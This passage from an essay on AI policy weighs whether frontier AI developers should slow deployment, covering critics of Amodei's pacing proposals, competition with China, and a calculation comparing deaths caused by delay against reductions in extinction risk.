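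Critics disagree about what is wrong with these plans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. Limits that froze the companies' positions would suit the leader. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries instead that slowing down would help China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

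Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not by itself give a country more factories, energy or allies. Bauschard also questions whether the American government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those advantages.

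Competition is also a limited excuse, even by the developers' own figures. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If their lead is six months, they could all delay for three and still be ahead. Competition with China might then justify staying in front, but not going as fast as possible. Competition between American companies is an even weaker excuse, because Congress could bind them all with one law. Until it does, the excuse is partly valid, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one.

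A company's behaviour can help show whether competition really forces it to deploy or is a convenient excuse. A company that continues only because of its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all, let outsiders check its compliance, and say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by giving evaluators access and proposing legislation. OpenAI has proposed limits that would constrain its own products. Neither company's proposals give non-users a vote on the limits, which is a version of Karpf's complaint.

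### The people who die while others wait

Delaying deployment also harms people who did not consent to the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die each day, or 7.1 million in six weeks. AI could not have saved most of them, and much of the medical benefit may come from models already on the market. But if a new model would eventually prevent 1% of deaths, postponing it by six weeks would result in about 71,000 more deaths.

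That is a terrible loss, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 112,000. Even if the model would have prevented every death in the world during the six-week delay, a reduction of about 1 in 1,100 would be enough. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller than that, or that the extra work would barely reduce it, should oppose the delay.

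A cancer patient who dies during a delay also has a different complaint from a bystander killed by a reckless release. The patient lost a chance of being saved, while the developer endangered the bystander's life. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, but utilitarians usually disagree, and a patient's family might find that little comfort. The distinction matters less if patients can use a medical model while the developer holds back the more dangerous general one.

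Delay can also give companies and governments time to consult the public. Amodei says that society must have a say in how companies use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. A six-week pause is too short to hold an election, but a company could publish its test results and legislators could question it about them before training resumes.
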